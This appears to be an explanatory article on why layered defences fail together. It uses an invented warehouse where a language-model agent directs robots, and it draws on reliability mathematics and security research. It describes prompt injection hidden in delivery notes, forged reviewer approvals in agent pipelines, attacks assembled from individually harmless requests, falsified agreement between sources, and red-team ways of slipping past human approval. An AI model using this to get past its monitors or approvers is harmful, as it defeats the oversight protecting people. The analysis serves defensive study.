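# Correlated failure of layered defences under attacks on several surfaces at once

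## What are layered defences, and what does it mean for them to fail together?

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several layers, so that the failure of one is not enough to cause harm. A layer is one defence that can stop or detect an attack by itself, such as a password check, a filter on a language model's answers or a fence around a machine. Every defence has weaknesses, but another layer may stop an attack that gets past the first. A second layer helps only to the extent that it stops attacks the first lets through. If both layers have the same weakness, the second adds little protection.

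### From battlefields to reactors and networks

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from military strategy. A commander places forces both on the front line and far behind it, gives up some ground on purpose, and lets the attacker lose momentum against one position after another. Concentric castles worked in a similar way, with ditches and outer walls that slowed an army before it reached the keep. Military layers mostly delay the attacker, and an outer layer such as a ditch was not expected to defeat an army by itself.

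Nuclear engineers turned the idea into a design rule. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), traced its history in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). Designers began by putting several physical barriers between radioactive material and the environment. The barriers themselves needed protection, however, so designers added levels of equipment and procedure to keep them intact. The group describes five such levels:

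- conservative design and good construction, which prevent abnormal operation
- control and surveillance systems, which catch abnormal operation when it happens anyway
- engineered safety features, for the accidents that the designers planned for
- accident management, for the severe accidents beyond those
- off-site emergency response, which limits the harm from a release

Each level takes over when the one before it fails, and the advisory group calls their independence "a key element" of the scheme. A failure at one level, or even a combination of failures at several, should not spread to later levels. The IAEA's safety fundamentals also require consecutive, independent levels that would all have to fail before anyone came to harm.

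The advisory group also acknowledges that independence is sometimes hard to achieve. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it, so plants have fire zones and keep redundant safety lines physically apart. Independent levels of defence may not be feasible against a sudden failure of the reactor pressure vessel, so designers rely on choice of materials, regular inspection and extra safety margins. Early designers planned for one initiating event at a time, and engineers added measures for the complete loss of redundant systems only after experience with severe accidents. In 2024 the group's chair still described the principle, in a later IAEA volume, as fundamental for every type of nuclear installation.

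Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, credits the US National Security Agency (NSA) with first applying the military strategy to computer networks. The agency's undated paper, *Defense in Depth*, mainly concerns attacks by nation states, terrorists, criminals, hackers and corporate competitors. Because these adversaries can attack from several points, through insiders as well as outsiders, the NSA advises organisations to place defences in several locations. It also advises them to put more than one defence between an adversary and a target, reasoning that even the best products have weaknesses that someone will eventually find.

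The agency says each of these defences must present "unique obstacles" and should detect attacks as well as block them. Its example is a pair of firewalls, one at the outer boundary of a network and one further in. How far two firewalls are unique obstacles depends on how much they differ, and two copies of the same product with the same settings would hardly qualify. One definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly requires "heterogeneous security technologies", meaning technologies of different kinds.

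AI developers have also adopted this strategy. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a briefing for policymakers and researchers that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release to limit the damage when any one of them fails.

### The Swiss cheese model

People often picture layered defence as a row of slices of Swiss cheese. The psychologist James Reason gave this picture its familiar form in an article for doctors, *Human error* (2000). Each slice is a defensive layer, and each hole is a weakness in it. Some layers are engineered (alarms, physical barriers, automatic shutdowns), while others depend on people or procedures. The holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but harm occurs when holes in many slices line up for a moment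 and a hazard passes through them.

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the origins of the Swiss cheese model. Reason had been using a medical metaphor, in which faults lie dormant in an organisation like pathogens in a body. In 1987 the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a set of overlapping planes, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee proposed the Swiss cheese image a few years later.

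Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect on the defences is usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from designers, managers and the writers of procedures. Examples are an alarm that nobody trusts and a procedure that nobody can follow, and they may lie dormant for years before they matter. His example of active failure is Chernobyl, where operators broke plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems, though he adds that such acts nearly always have a long causal history. Chernobyl fits the picture of holes lining up by chance a little awkwardly, because the same people opened the holes one after another.

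The same diagram now illustrates AI safeguards. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces a version in which several layers make up for one another's flaws.

### Three places where defences sit

An AI system that directs machines can have defences in three places, and the layers in each place have rather different weaknesses.

The first is infrastructure, which consists of the networks, accounts and computers the system runs on. Access control checks credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, and determines which data and commands the holder may use. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where a program can run without reaching the rest of the network. Neither defence has to interpret what a request means, so anyone with a valid credential gets the access it allows, whatever they intend.

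Other layers act on model reasoning, meaning what a model reads and decides. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they filter inputs and outputs. A filter may be a model judge, which is a language model that decides whether an input, output or action is allowed. A judge specially trained for this task is called a guard model. A judge can also check an AI agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. Because these layers respond to meaning, an attacker can try to mislead them with words. In prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model treats them as commands.

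The last place for a defence is the physical environment. A sensor can stop a robot when something comes too close. An interlock allows a dangerous state only under a set condition, for example by cutting the power to a machine when someone opens its cage door. A barrier keeps people and machines apart. Many of these are rule layers, which apply fixed, hand-written rules without a learned model. Clever wording has no direct effect on them, but a blocked sensor or a wrongly set distance does.

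Official definitions also allow for this spread. The Philippine definition, collected with others in Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, covers physical, personnel and technical measures. Personnel measures apply in all three places, since people issue the credentials, configure the judge and set the stopping distance.

Defences in different places look independent, but they are not always. Gregoire makes this point about the physical protection of nuclear sites in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*. The barriers resemble defence in depth, but they are not independent, because they all detect or delay an intruder and all fail if no guards respond.

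### An invented warehouse

An invented example makes the remaining terms easier to follow. The site does not exist, and its numbers are there for easy arithmetic.

A warehouse company uses a language-model agent to direct its robots. The agent reads orders, stock records and delivery notes, plans the robots' movements and sends them commands. The company wants above all to prevent an attacker from making a robot drive into a person, and it has one layer in each place:

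- Access control decides who may change the agent's data and who may send commands to the robots.
- A model judge reads every action that the agent plans and blocks the dangerous ones.
- A scanner on each robot stops it when a person is near, whatever command the robot has received.

Each of the three layers has a miss rate of 10%, meaning it fails to stop 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, access control alone would let 100 through, as would the judge alone or the scanner alone.

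A layer's miss rate depends on the set of attacks it is measured against. A judge that misses 10% of crude attacks may miss a much larger share of careful ones. A layer can also miss an attack while working exactly as designed. Suppose a supplier with permission to file delivery notes hides an instruction to the agent in one of them. Nobody has stolen a credential, so access control doesn't block the note, but the attack still counts as one of its misses.

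The company cares most about the joint miss rate, the share of attacks that every layer fails to stop. The three separate miss rates don't determine it, because it also depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. If their misses are independent, 1 attack in 1,000 gets past all three layers, but if they all miss the same attacks, 100 in 1,000 get through and two of the layers add nothing.

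### Common causes, cascades and several surfaces

Correlated failure means that layers fail on the same attacks more often than they would if their failures were independent. The term describes this pattern, whatever its cause.

Layers can fail together because of a common cause, which is a single fault, dependency or attacker action that disables several of them. The earthquake at the nuclear plant is an example. In computing, the NSA singles out the systems that manage cryptographic keys as lucrative targets because they support all the other security technologies. The warehouse's defences would have a common cause of failure if one administrator's account controlled both the access rights and the judge's settings.

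In a cascade, the failure of one layer causes the next to fail. An attacker with a stolen login might change the records that show which aisles are closed to people. The judge then checks a dangerous plan against false records and approves it. The attacker has not tampered with the judge, which would have blocked the plan if the records had been accurate.

Layers can also fail together without either of these, for instance because they share a blind spot or because some attacks are hard for any defence to stop.

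NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as all the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For attacks that combine several of these points, it is more useful to count each one as a separate attack surface, a place where an attacker can first act on the system. The warehouse has at least three: the login page, the delivery notes that the agent reads, and the floor that the scanners monitor. In the Swiss cheese picture, a single arrow enters at the first slice and must pass through the rest in order. An attacker who can act on all three surfaces doesn't have to follow that order, and can attack each layer from whichever side is weakest.

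### Why an attacker is different from a random fault

Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that Reason's model directs attention "to randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". The holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they align. Except in events such as earthquakes, this is often a fair description of how worn parts and honest slips cause harm, since a worn part in a scanner is no more likely to fail when the judge is out of service.

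If the company switches the judge off for one hour a week to update it, a random fault will seldom fall within that hour, but an attacker who knows the schedule can wait for it.

An attacker can also keep partial successes, whereas two short-lived random faults have to coincide to do harm. Someone who has found a way past access control can keep it secret for a month while looking for a way past the judge. The nuclear advisory group holds that having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant with one of them missing. Operators can follow that rule only if they know an element is missing, and a skilled intruder makes sure that access control still appears to work normally.

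An adaptive attacker changes the attack after learning which defences are present. Reason finds some encouragement in the fact that organisations can identify and remedy latent conditions before an accident, but an attacker can look for the same conditions and stop after finding one complete path through the layers. If the company measured the 10% miss rates on last year's attacks, they apply to attackers who had not yet studied these particular layers. Against an attacker who has, each miss rate may be higher, and the misses may overlap more, because the attacker keeps whatever gets past every layer and discards the rest.

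Searching for aligned holes still takes effort and carries risk. The NSA wants every layer to detect as well as protect because detection raises the adversary's risk and can make a successful penetration require more resources than the adversary has. An attacker exposed by the first alarm may not get a second try. Some layers are invisible from outside, and interfering with the warehouse floor generally requires someone to be there. A real attacker therefore falls somewhere between blind chance and a perfect search, but exactly where is hard to say without a specific case.

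The evidence therefore needs to show how far the joint miss rate exceeds the rate that independence predicts. For the warehouse, the company needs to know whether the number of successful attacks in 1,000 is close to 1, close to 100 or somewhere in between. It cannot find this out by testing each layer separately. It would have to run the same attacks against all three layers and record which layers failed against each attack.

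## How much protection is lost when failures are correlated?

If layers fail independently, their joint miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates. At 10% each, the warehouse's three layers together miss 1 attack in 1,000 (0.1%), and any two of them miss 1%. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply this rule to the safeguards around a language model. They suppose that the model refuses 60% of the prompt injections that users type in, an input filter catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. Then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get past all three. They chose these rates for illustration rather than measuring them. They treat the product only as a starting point because safeguards can share weaknesses. For example, two filters that cannot parse the same language will miss the same attacks.

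Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will jointly miss 1% only if the scanner also misses 10% of the attacks that the judge missed, and those attacks may be unusual. If the scanner misses 40% of them, the two layers jointly miss 4% of all attacks, although each still misses 10% on its own.

### The overlap between two layers

To measure the overlap, give each layer a score for every attack: 1 if the layer misses the attack and 0 if it stops it. The correlation ρ (rho) between the two sets of scores is 0 when the layers' misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use it to write the joint miss rate of two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

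joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This formula is an identity, so it holds whatever causes the overlap. The product of an attack's two scores is 1 only if both layers miss it, so the average product is the joint miss rate. Subtracting p₁p₂ from that average gives the covariance of the scores, and dividing the covariance by the product of their standard deviations gives ρ. The square root in the formula comes from these standard deviations, because a score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). When ρ is 0, the formula reduces to the product rule, and the joint miss rate is p₁p₂.

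For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 1% plus ρ times 9%. That gives 3.7% at a correlation of 0.3 and 5.5% at 0.5. A correlation of 0.3, which many statisticians would call modest, therefore lets through nearly four times as many attacks as the product rule predicts. This ratio grows as the layers get better. For two layers that each miss only 1%, the product rule predicts a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but with a correlation of 0.3 the rate is about 0.31%, roughly thirty times as high.

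The company can put limits on the joint rate even without knowing the correlation. The joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, because an attack that gets past both layers must get past the better one. It also cannot fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1, or below zero when that sum is negative. If two layers each miss 60 of 100 attacks, at least 20 attacks must get past both, because the misses add up to 120. If each layer misses 10%, the limits are 0% and 10%, a range too wide to be of much use.

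When two layers have different miss rates, their correlation ρ can't reach 1, which makes it harder to interpret. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the highest possible value as √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller miss rate. If the judge misses 10% of attacks and a filter misses 40%, their correlation can't exceed about 0.41. At that value, every attack that the judge misses also gets past the filter, so the filter adds no protection. Between two layers that each miss 10%, the same correlation would give a joint miss rate of 4.7%, less than half of what one layer misses. Comparing correlations across pairs of layers therefore requires knowing the maximum for each pair.

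The identity also requires both layers to face the same attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that real layers often run in sequence, and an earlier one may change the text a later one receives. If a tester prepares one attack for the judge and a different one for access control, correlating the results reveals something about which goals an attacker can reach past each layer, but it doesn't give the joint miss rate.

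### Why pairs do not settle the matter for three layers

The company cannot work out how often all three layers fail together from measurements of each pair. Suppose that each layer misses 100 attacks in 1,000 and that each pair jointly misses 37, a correlation of 0.3. If all three pairs miss the same 37 attacks, those 37 get past every layer. If each pair misses a separate 37, the remaining layer always stops them and nothing gets through. The pairwise figures are consistent with any number of attacks from 0 to 37 getting past all three layers.

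The product rule can also underestimate the joint miss rate of three layers when every pair has zero correlation. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, both layers in any pair will miss 10 attacks in 1,000, and these could be the same 10 for all three pairs. The joint miss rate would then be 1%, ten times the product rule's 0.1%, even though any two layers tested together would appear independent.

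Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, raised a similar objection to an earlier model of programs that back each other up. That model calculated the chance of three or more programs failing together from the chances for pairs. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe this, since the chance of failing together probably varies from one input to the next.

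Testing all three layers at once avoids the problem, but it takes a lot of attacks. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials in a row without a failure. The warehouse company would thus have to launch some 4,600 attacks, each stopped by at least one layer, before it could claim the 0.1% failure rate it gets from multiplying the layers' failure rates. Even then, the claim would cover only attacks like the ones in the test.

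### A cause that disables every layer

The correlation measures how much the layers' failures overlap but doesn't show why. Reliability engineers often start by assuming a common cause and describe its size with the beta factor, which is the share of each layer's failures that comes from a cause that disables all the layers. Yang explains it as the probability that, when one channel of a redundant system fails, a common cause takes out the others too.

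Suppose that one maintenance account in the warehouse controls the access rights, the judge's settings and the scanners' stopping distance. An attack through that account gets past everything. If such attacks make up a tenth of each layer's misses, the beta factor is 0.1. Each layer's 10% miss rate then splits into 1% from the shared account and 9% from weaknesses of its own, which the model treats as independent. For n layers, the joint miss rate is approximately

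1% + (9%)ⁿ

Two layers miss about 1.81% of attacks and three miss about 1.07%. A fourth lowers the rate to just under 1.01%, but adding more layers can't bring it below 1%, because none of them affects the attacks that come through the account.

This common cause barely shows in the correlation between two layers. The 1.81% corresponds to a ρ of only 0.09, which a company testing two layers might well ignore. Yet with three layers, the joint miss rate is already more than ten times the 0.1% given by the product rule. A small common cause does little harm with two layers, but it comes to dominate the joint miss rate as layers are added, because the probability that they all fail independently keeps shrinking.

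Correlation also changes which improvements help most. If the company halves every layer's own weaknesses, from 9% to 4.5%, the three-layer failure rate falls from 1.07% to about 1.01%. If it leaves those weaknesses at 9% but splits up the maintenance account so that no single login controls everything, the rate falls to about 0.07%.

The beta factor is a fair summary for faults that happen by chance, if engineers have good records of how often they happen. It is weaker in security because the 1% is based on how often past attackers happened to use the account, and an attacker who learns what the account controls has no reason to use anything else.

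### Attacks that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together when they share no component. Eckhardt and Lee worked this out for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and the teams' programs tend to fail on the same hard ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that the same kind of probabilistic reasoning applies to security, in areas such as intrusion detection. An attack takes the place of the input, and a defensive layer takes the place of the program.

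In these terms, the difficulty of an attack is the probability that a layer misses it, where the layer is a random choice from all those that developers might have built for the job. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the developers work separately, so that for any one attack the layers' misses are independent. If an attack has difficulty θ, two layers both miss it with probability θ². The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all attacks, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

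joint miss rate = p² + Var(difficulty)

Here p is the average difficulty, which is also each layer's expected miss rate. A variance can't be negative, so the joint rate is never lower than the product rule's p². The two are equal only when every attack is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee think constant difficulty is unlikely in most applications. They also note that dependence comes from variation in difficulty, not from high difficulty itself, so easy attacks can produce it too.

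They illustrate this with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin then lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. Neither coin affects the other, so the excess comes entirely from the condition they share.

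The effect is much larger in the warehouse. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy to stop, and each layer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses 82% of those. Each layer's average miss rate is still 10%, since 0.9 × 2% is 1.8% and 0.1 × 82% is 8.2%. Two layers jointly miss 0.04% of the easy attacks and 67% of the hard ones, which comes to 6.76% overall, whereas the product rule predicts 1%.

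Conditional probability gives the same answer. Before any layer screens an attack, there is a 10% chance that it is hard. Once one layer has missed it, that chance rises to 82%. The next layer therefore receives mostly hard attacks, and misses about 68% of all the attacks that reach it.

Adding more layers lowers the miss rate slowly. Three layers jointly miss 5.5% of attacks. The company would need twelve layers of this kind to get below the 1% that the product rule predicts for two, and twenty-four to get below the 0.1% that it predicts for three. Difficulty sets no floor on the miss rate here, unlike the common cause, because each layer still has an 18% chance of stopping a hard attack. An attack with a difficulty of 100% would get past any number of layers.

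The two explanations are closely related. A common cause amounts to a small group of attacks whose difficulty is 100%, alongside a larger group that layers miss independently. Littlewood makes this connection for redundant systems in general in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, and explains common failures by how a component's chance of failing varies with its operating environment.

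All of these figures depend on attackers sending the same mixture of easy and hard attacks as before. An attacker who can tell them apart will send only hard attacks, which get past two layers 67% of the time and three layers 55% of the time.

The effect also appears in the calculation by Darapaneni and colleagues, even though they assume that the layers fail independently within each type of attack. Their three layers let through 6% of the injections that users type in, but 42% of those hidden in documents that the model retrieves, which seldom pass through the input filter. In an equal mixture of the two types, 24% of attacks get through, but multiplying the three layers' average miss rates gives only about 20%. An organisation that tests each layer on the mixture and multiplies the results will underestimate how many attacks get through, even if the layers fail independently within each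 type.

Nobody had measured a distribution of difficulty, so Eckhardt and Lee invented several to see how large the error from assuming independence could become. In one, a single program failed on average once in 5,000 runs, and the system failed only if a majority of its programs did. If the programs failed independently, five would bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it took seventeen.

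In the warehouse, any one layer can stop an attack, so adding a layer never raises the joint miss rate. But if a company blocks only what most judges on a panel of models reject, adding judges can raise the miss rate. With the easy and hard attacks above, one judge misses 10%, a panel of three misses 9.3% and a panel of five misses 9.6%. A larger panel is more likely to reject easy attacks but also more likely to approve hard ones. Eckhardt and Lee also found that failures fell and then rose as programs were added in one of their examples, where seven programs failed less often than any other number.

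### Layers with different weak spots

Eckhardt and Lee use a single measure of difficulty for all layers. That is a reasonable description of teams who work separately with similar training and tools, but layers of different designs may struggle with different attacks. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model by giving each method of development its own difficulty for each input. As Littlewood and colleagues write it, the formula for one layer from method A and one from method B becomes

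joint miss rate = p_A p_B + Cov(difficulty for A, difficulty for B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when attacks that are hard for one design tend to be easy for the other, and the joint miss rate is then lower than the product of the two designs' individual miss rates.

Suppose that half of all attacks are hidden in long documents and half in short ones. One judge misses 18% of those in long documents and 2% of those in short ones, and a judge of another design does the reverse. Each misses 10% of attacks overall, but only 0.36% get past both. If both judges were weak on long documents, 1.64% would get past both. The opposite strengths also protect against an attacker who chooses which length of document to use, because either kind of attack gets past the pair 0.36% of the time. That protection lasts only until the attacker finds a third kind of attack that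 both designs handle badly.

There is little reason to count on a negative covariance in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation of difficulty for two sets of programs. It was positive for the programs from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, and negative for a set that Littlewood and colleagues regard as rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation for a real system, but they think it reasonable to assume that two methods will always differ somewhat. If so, the single-difficulty model is the most pessimistic case, and using different methods lowers the joint rate as long as the individual miss rates stay the same.

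Both models describe averages over all the layers that developers might have built, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Two judges from the same process might share no misses, for example. For layers that already exist, the two-layer identity still gives the joint miss rate as the product of their individual miss rates plus the covariance of their actual misses. The models explain why independence would be surprising, but a company still has to measure its own layers.

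### How many layers is a stack worth?

A joint miss rate of 3.7% is hard to judge without knowing how good the layers were to begin with. Yang therefore converts it into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint rate, if each missed attacks at the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates. (For two layers, the geometric mean is the square root of their product.) Writing g for that mean, the number n is the solution of gⁿ = joint miss rate:

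n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Two independent layers give a value of 2, and three give 3. For the warehouse, where every layer misses 10%, the cases so far give the following values.

| How the layers overlap | Attacks past two layers, per 1,000 | Equivalent layers | Attacks past three layers, per 1,000 | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 2.00 | 1 | 3.00 |
| A tenth of misses from a shared cause | 18 | 1.74 | 11 | 1.97 |
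| Correlation of 0.3 in every pair | 37 | 1.43 | 0 to 37 | 1.43 or more |
| Correlation of 0.5 in every pair | 55 | 1.26 | 10 to 55 | 1.26 to 2.00 |
| Easy and hard attacks | 68 | 1.17 | 55 | 1.26 |
| Identical misses | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |

With the shared cause, three layers are worth slightly less than two independent ones. With the easy and hard attacks, the company's three layers are worth one and a quarter independent ones. The two judges with opposite strengths would be worth 2.44, because a negative covariance makes a pair worth more than two independent layers. In Yang's measurements of model judges that check agents' actions, a pair was mostly worth about 1.2 to 1.6 layers.

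The number n has a minimum that depends on how unequal the layers' miss rates are. It reaches this minimum when every attack that the best layer misses also gets past all the others. The joint miss rate then equals the best layer's miss rate, and n equals ln(best layer's miss rate) / ln(g). The minimum is exactly 1 when the miss rates are equal and higher when they differ. The judge that misses 10% and the filter that misses 40% have a geometric mean miss rate of 20%, so their minimum is 1.43. Two equal layers with a correlation of 0.3 also score 1.43, but there the second layer stops 63 of every 100 attacks that the first misses. In the judge and filter pair, the filter may stop none of the attacks that the judge misses. Yang therefore reports the minimum next to every value, along with how far the value is above the minimum as a share of the distance from the minimum to full independence.

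A stack with a high score can still let many attacks through. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks score 2 and let through a quarter of them. Two identical layers that each miss 1% score only 1 but let through just 1%. The score also can't be calculated when a test finds no joint misses, because the logarithm of zero has no finite value. Such a test can give only a lower limit for n, which may be low if the test used few attacks.

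### What a second layer still adds

A second layer can still add protection when its failures are positively correlated with the first layer's. Alotaibi and Ahmed give its contribution as p₁ multiplied by the share of the first layer's misses that the second one stops, which is above zero whenever the second layer stops anything that gets past the first. In the example with easy and hard attacks, the first layer misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and the second stops 32 of those. It would stop 90 if the layers failed independently, but few companies would turn down a defence that stops about a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

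Software experiments have found similar gains. Littlewood and colleagues cite one in which a backup version of a program masked about 70% of the failures the main version would have had alone. They add that a second version is not necessarily the best use of the money, since the same effort might have improved the first one more.

A more correlated layer can also add more protection than a less correlated one if it misses fewer attacks on its own. Suppose that the company has one judge, faces the easy and hard attacks, and can afford one more layer. A similar judge would miss 10% of attacks, mostly the same ones as the first, and would leave a joint miss rate of 6.76%. A crude rule layer that missed 70% of both easy and hard attacks, independently of the judge, would leave 7%. The similar judge is therefore slightly better on the usual mixture of attacks. The rule layer is better against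 an attacker who sends only hard attacks, which get past the two judges 67% of the time but past the judge and the rule layer only 57% of the time.

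## How does an attack on several surfaces bring layers down together?

An attacker can make the layers fail together in five main ways, and the joint miss rate does not show which were used. Two of them are common causes and cascades. In composition, each layer receives only a harmless part of the attack. In false corroboration, an attacker manipulates two sources so that they agree and a cross-check passes. In selection, an attacker keeps only the attempts that get past every layer. One attack can combine several of these, and a common cause or a cascade may need only one surface.

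### One entry that spreads, or several entries

An attack that affects a company's data, model and robots may have entered through only one of them. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on embodied agents, which are robots or vehicles whose perception, planning or action depends on a large general-purpose model. It distinguishes an attack's entry surface, mechanism, propagation path and effect. The entry surface is the first boundary on which the attacker acts directly. The mechanism is the technique, such as prompt injection. The propagation path is the series of components that the attack then changes, and the effect is the resulting harm.

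Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in a delivery note to the warehouse. The agent obeys it and marks an aisle as closed to people, the judge reads the false record and approves a fast route, and a robot speeds down the aisle. The supplier acted directly only on the note, so the attack has one entry, though its effects spread to a record, a plan and the robot's movement. If the supplier also had someone cover the robot's scanner, the attack would have two entries.

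The company can end the single-entry attack by stopping the note or by breaking any link in the path that follows. When there are two entries, closing either one stops an attack that needs both. If the attacker needs only one, closing one leaves the other open, and the attacker will choose the weaker.

Another example from Liu and colleagues is harder to classify. An attacker tampers with a robot's model during training so that the robot misbehaves when its camera sees a particular object. Liu and colleagues treat the training stage as the entry point and the object as a trigger. But if the attacker has to put the object in front of the camera, the attack needs access to both the model's supply chain and the robot's surroundings, so in practice it uses two surfaces.

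The survey can't show how often attacks target several surfaces at once. Its 58 attack records cover an average of about 2.6 surfaces each, but that figure includes surfaces that an attack reached only by spreading.

### Shared dependencies and chains of failure

If all three of the warehouse's layers download their settings from one server, that server can be a common cause, like a shared administrator's account. An attacker may also be able to remove a layer without taking over a machine. If the agent goes ahead when the judge doesn't answer, crashing the computer that runs the judge is enough. If the agent waits for an answer, the crash stops work but lets nothing dangerous through.

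In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) measured how a common cause affects a chain of agents. In their test system, one language-model agent gathered information, another reviewed each proposed action, and a program carried out the approved actions on a store of email records. The researchers replaced the reviewer with a routine that forged approvals. With no other checks in place, every unsafe action went ahead.

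They then added two checks, separately and together. One required a digital signature on each approval, and the other compared the action with a fixed policy. When the attacker also held the signing key, the signature check alone stopped no unsafe actions, while the policy check alone stopped them all. A signature proves who approved an action, not whether the action is allowed. If the reviewer holds the key, an attacker who takes over the reviewer defeats both the review and the signature check.

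The policy's perfect record in that comparison shows that the program enforced its rules, but not that it could recognise danger, because the policy came from the same labels that the researchers used to score the results. A policy written without the labels also held in a separate test, although the same team wrote it. The researchers also started with the reviewer already compromised, so they measured what happens after an attacker takes it over, not how often attackers manage to do so.

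In a cascade, the layers need not share anything at the start. An intruder who falsifies the warehouse's aisle records misleads the judge, as described earlier, and can also make the scanner fail. If the robots use a shorter stopping distance in aisles recorded as closed to people, one false entry both gets the judge's approval and reduces the scanner's safety margin.

Liu and colleagues argue that even a faultless program for verifying robots' plans will approve a dangerous plan if someone has forged the description of the world that the program relies on. Published defences may be exposed to this problem, because few of them protect that description. Of the 61 defence records in their survey, 46 cover the point where a model issues actions, 8 cover the robot's description of the world, and 2 cover the networks and services that connect its parts. These counts measure research attention,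 not how often such attacks happen.

A cascade can also reach the person who approves an agent's actions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* draws on twelve months of exercises by the company's red team, a group that tests systems by attacking them with their owners' permission. Microsoft warns against approval requests that rely on the agent's description of its planned action. If an attacker has misled the agent, it may describe a harmful action as routine, and the approver then decides on false information. Microsoft recommends writing the summary from the commands the agent would run.

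The failure of one layer does not always bring down the next. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports one combination of model and agent software in which the model complied with every attack, but none of the attacks was executed. The paper concludes that a model's compliance and an agent's execution are independent events. The result shows that an attack can still fail at execution after the model complies, but one such case can't establish that the two events are statistically independent.

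### Harmless parts

Composition is harder to detect because every layer works as intended. Suppose an attacker arranges for three requests to reach the warehouse on the same afternoon. A rush order sends a robot out at the highest permitted speed, a bulk order gives it the heaviest permitted load, and a cleaning request leaves the floor wet. Each request comes from an authorised account and is within the limits. But with that speed, load and wet floor combined, the robot needs four metres to stop, and its scanner covers only three metres ahead.

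Access control has accepted three valid requests, and the judge has approved three ordinary plans. The scanner detects a person at the correct distance, but the robot still hits them. Making each layer better at its own task would not help, because the danger comes from a combination that no layer was designed to check. Tests that send one request at a time would also miss it.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats harm from a combination of authorised actions as one way attacks on agents differ from attacks on simple chatbots. In practice, Microsoft's red team got past human approval with series of small steps that together called for review, though no single step clearly did. The testers could also plant information early in a session that influenced the agent's later decisions without triggering a control at any step. Detecting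 either technique requires analysis of the whole session, which most of the systems they tested lacked. Microsoft calls these techniques highly effective but gives no counts from which to calculate a miss rate.

Chu also offers a theorem that a control on one part of an agent has no power to detect an attack confined to another. The survey divides an agent into seven parts, ranging from the underlying model through memory and tools to governance. An attack that passes through memory, a tool and a second agent gives the controls on each of them something to detect. If an attack stays in one part, though, the theorem implies that defences on the other parts would provide no second chance to detect it, because each part's defences would cover different attacks.

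### False agreement

A company can try to catch false data by comparing sources. Suppose a robot may use its top speed in an aisle only if the staff schedule and an overhead camera both show that the aisle is empty. If an attacker changes only the schedule, the two sources disagree as soon as someone walks past the camera, which raises an alarm. If the attacker also blocks the camera's view, both sources show an empty aisle, so the robot passes the check and no alarm exposes the false schedule.

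Researchers have worked out this kind of attack in detail for power grids. A control centre estimates the state of its grid from thousands of measurements, and a program called a bad-data detector raises an alarm when the measurements don't fit the estimate. Lakshminarayana, Belmega and Poor (2020), in *Moving-Target Defense Against Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids via Game Theory*, consider an attacker who disconnects a transmission line and also falsifies the measurements sent to the control centre. The detector can generally catch the disconnection alone, because the power flows no longer match the control centre's model of the grid. False measurements that fit that model can cancel the mismatch completely. The operators then see an intact grid while the remaining lines carry the extra load, which may cause further outages.

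This result comes from mathematics and simulation, not from an attack on a working grid. An attacker who damages the line on site and separately breaks into the network needs two entries, but a single intrusion may supply both halves of the attack. Lakshminarayana and colleagues give the example of an attacker who exploits weaknesses in the control system to open the line's circuit breakers remotely, and the same weaknesses let the attacker alter the measurements.

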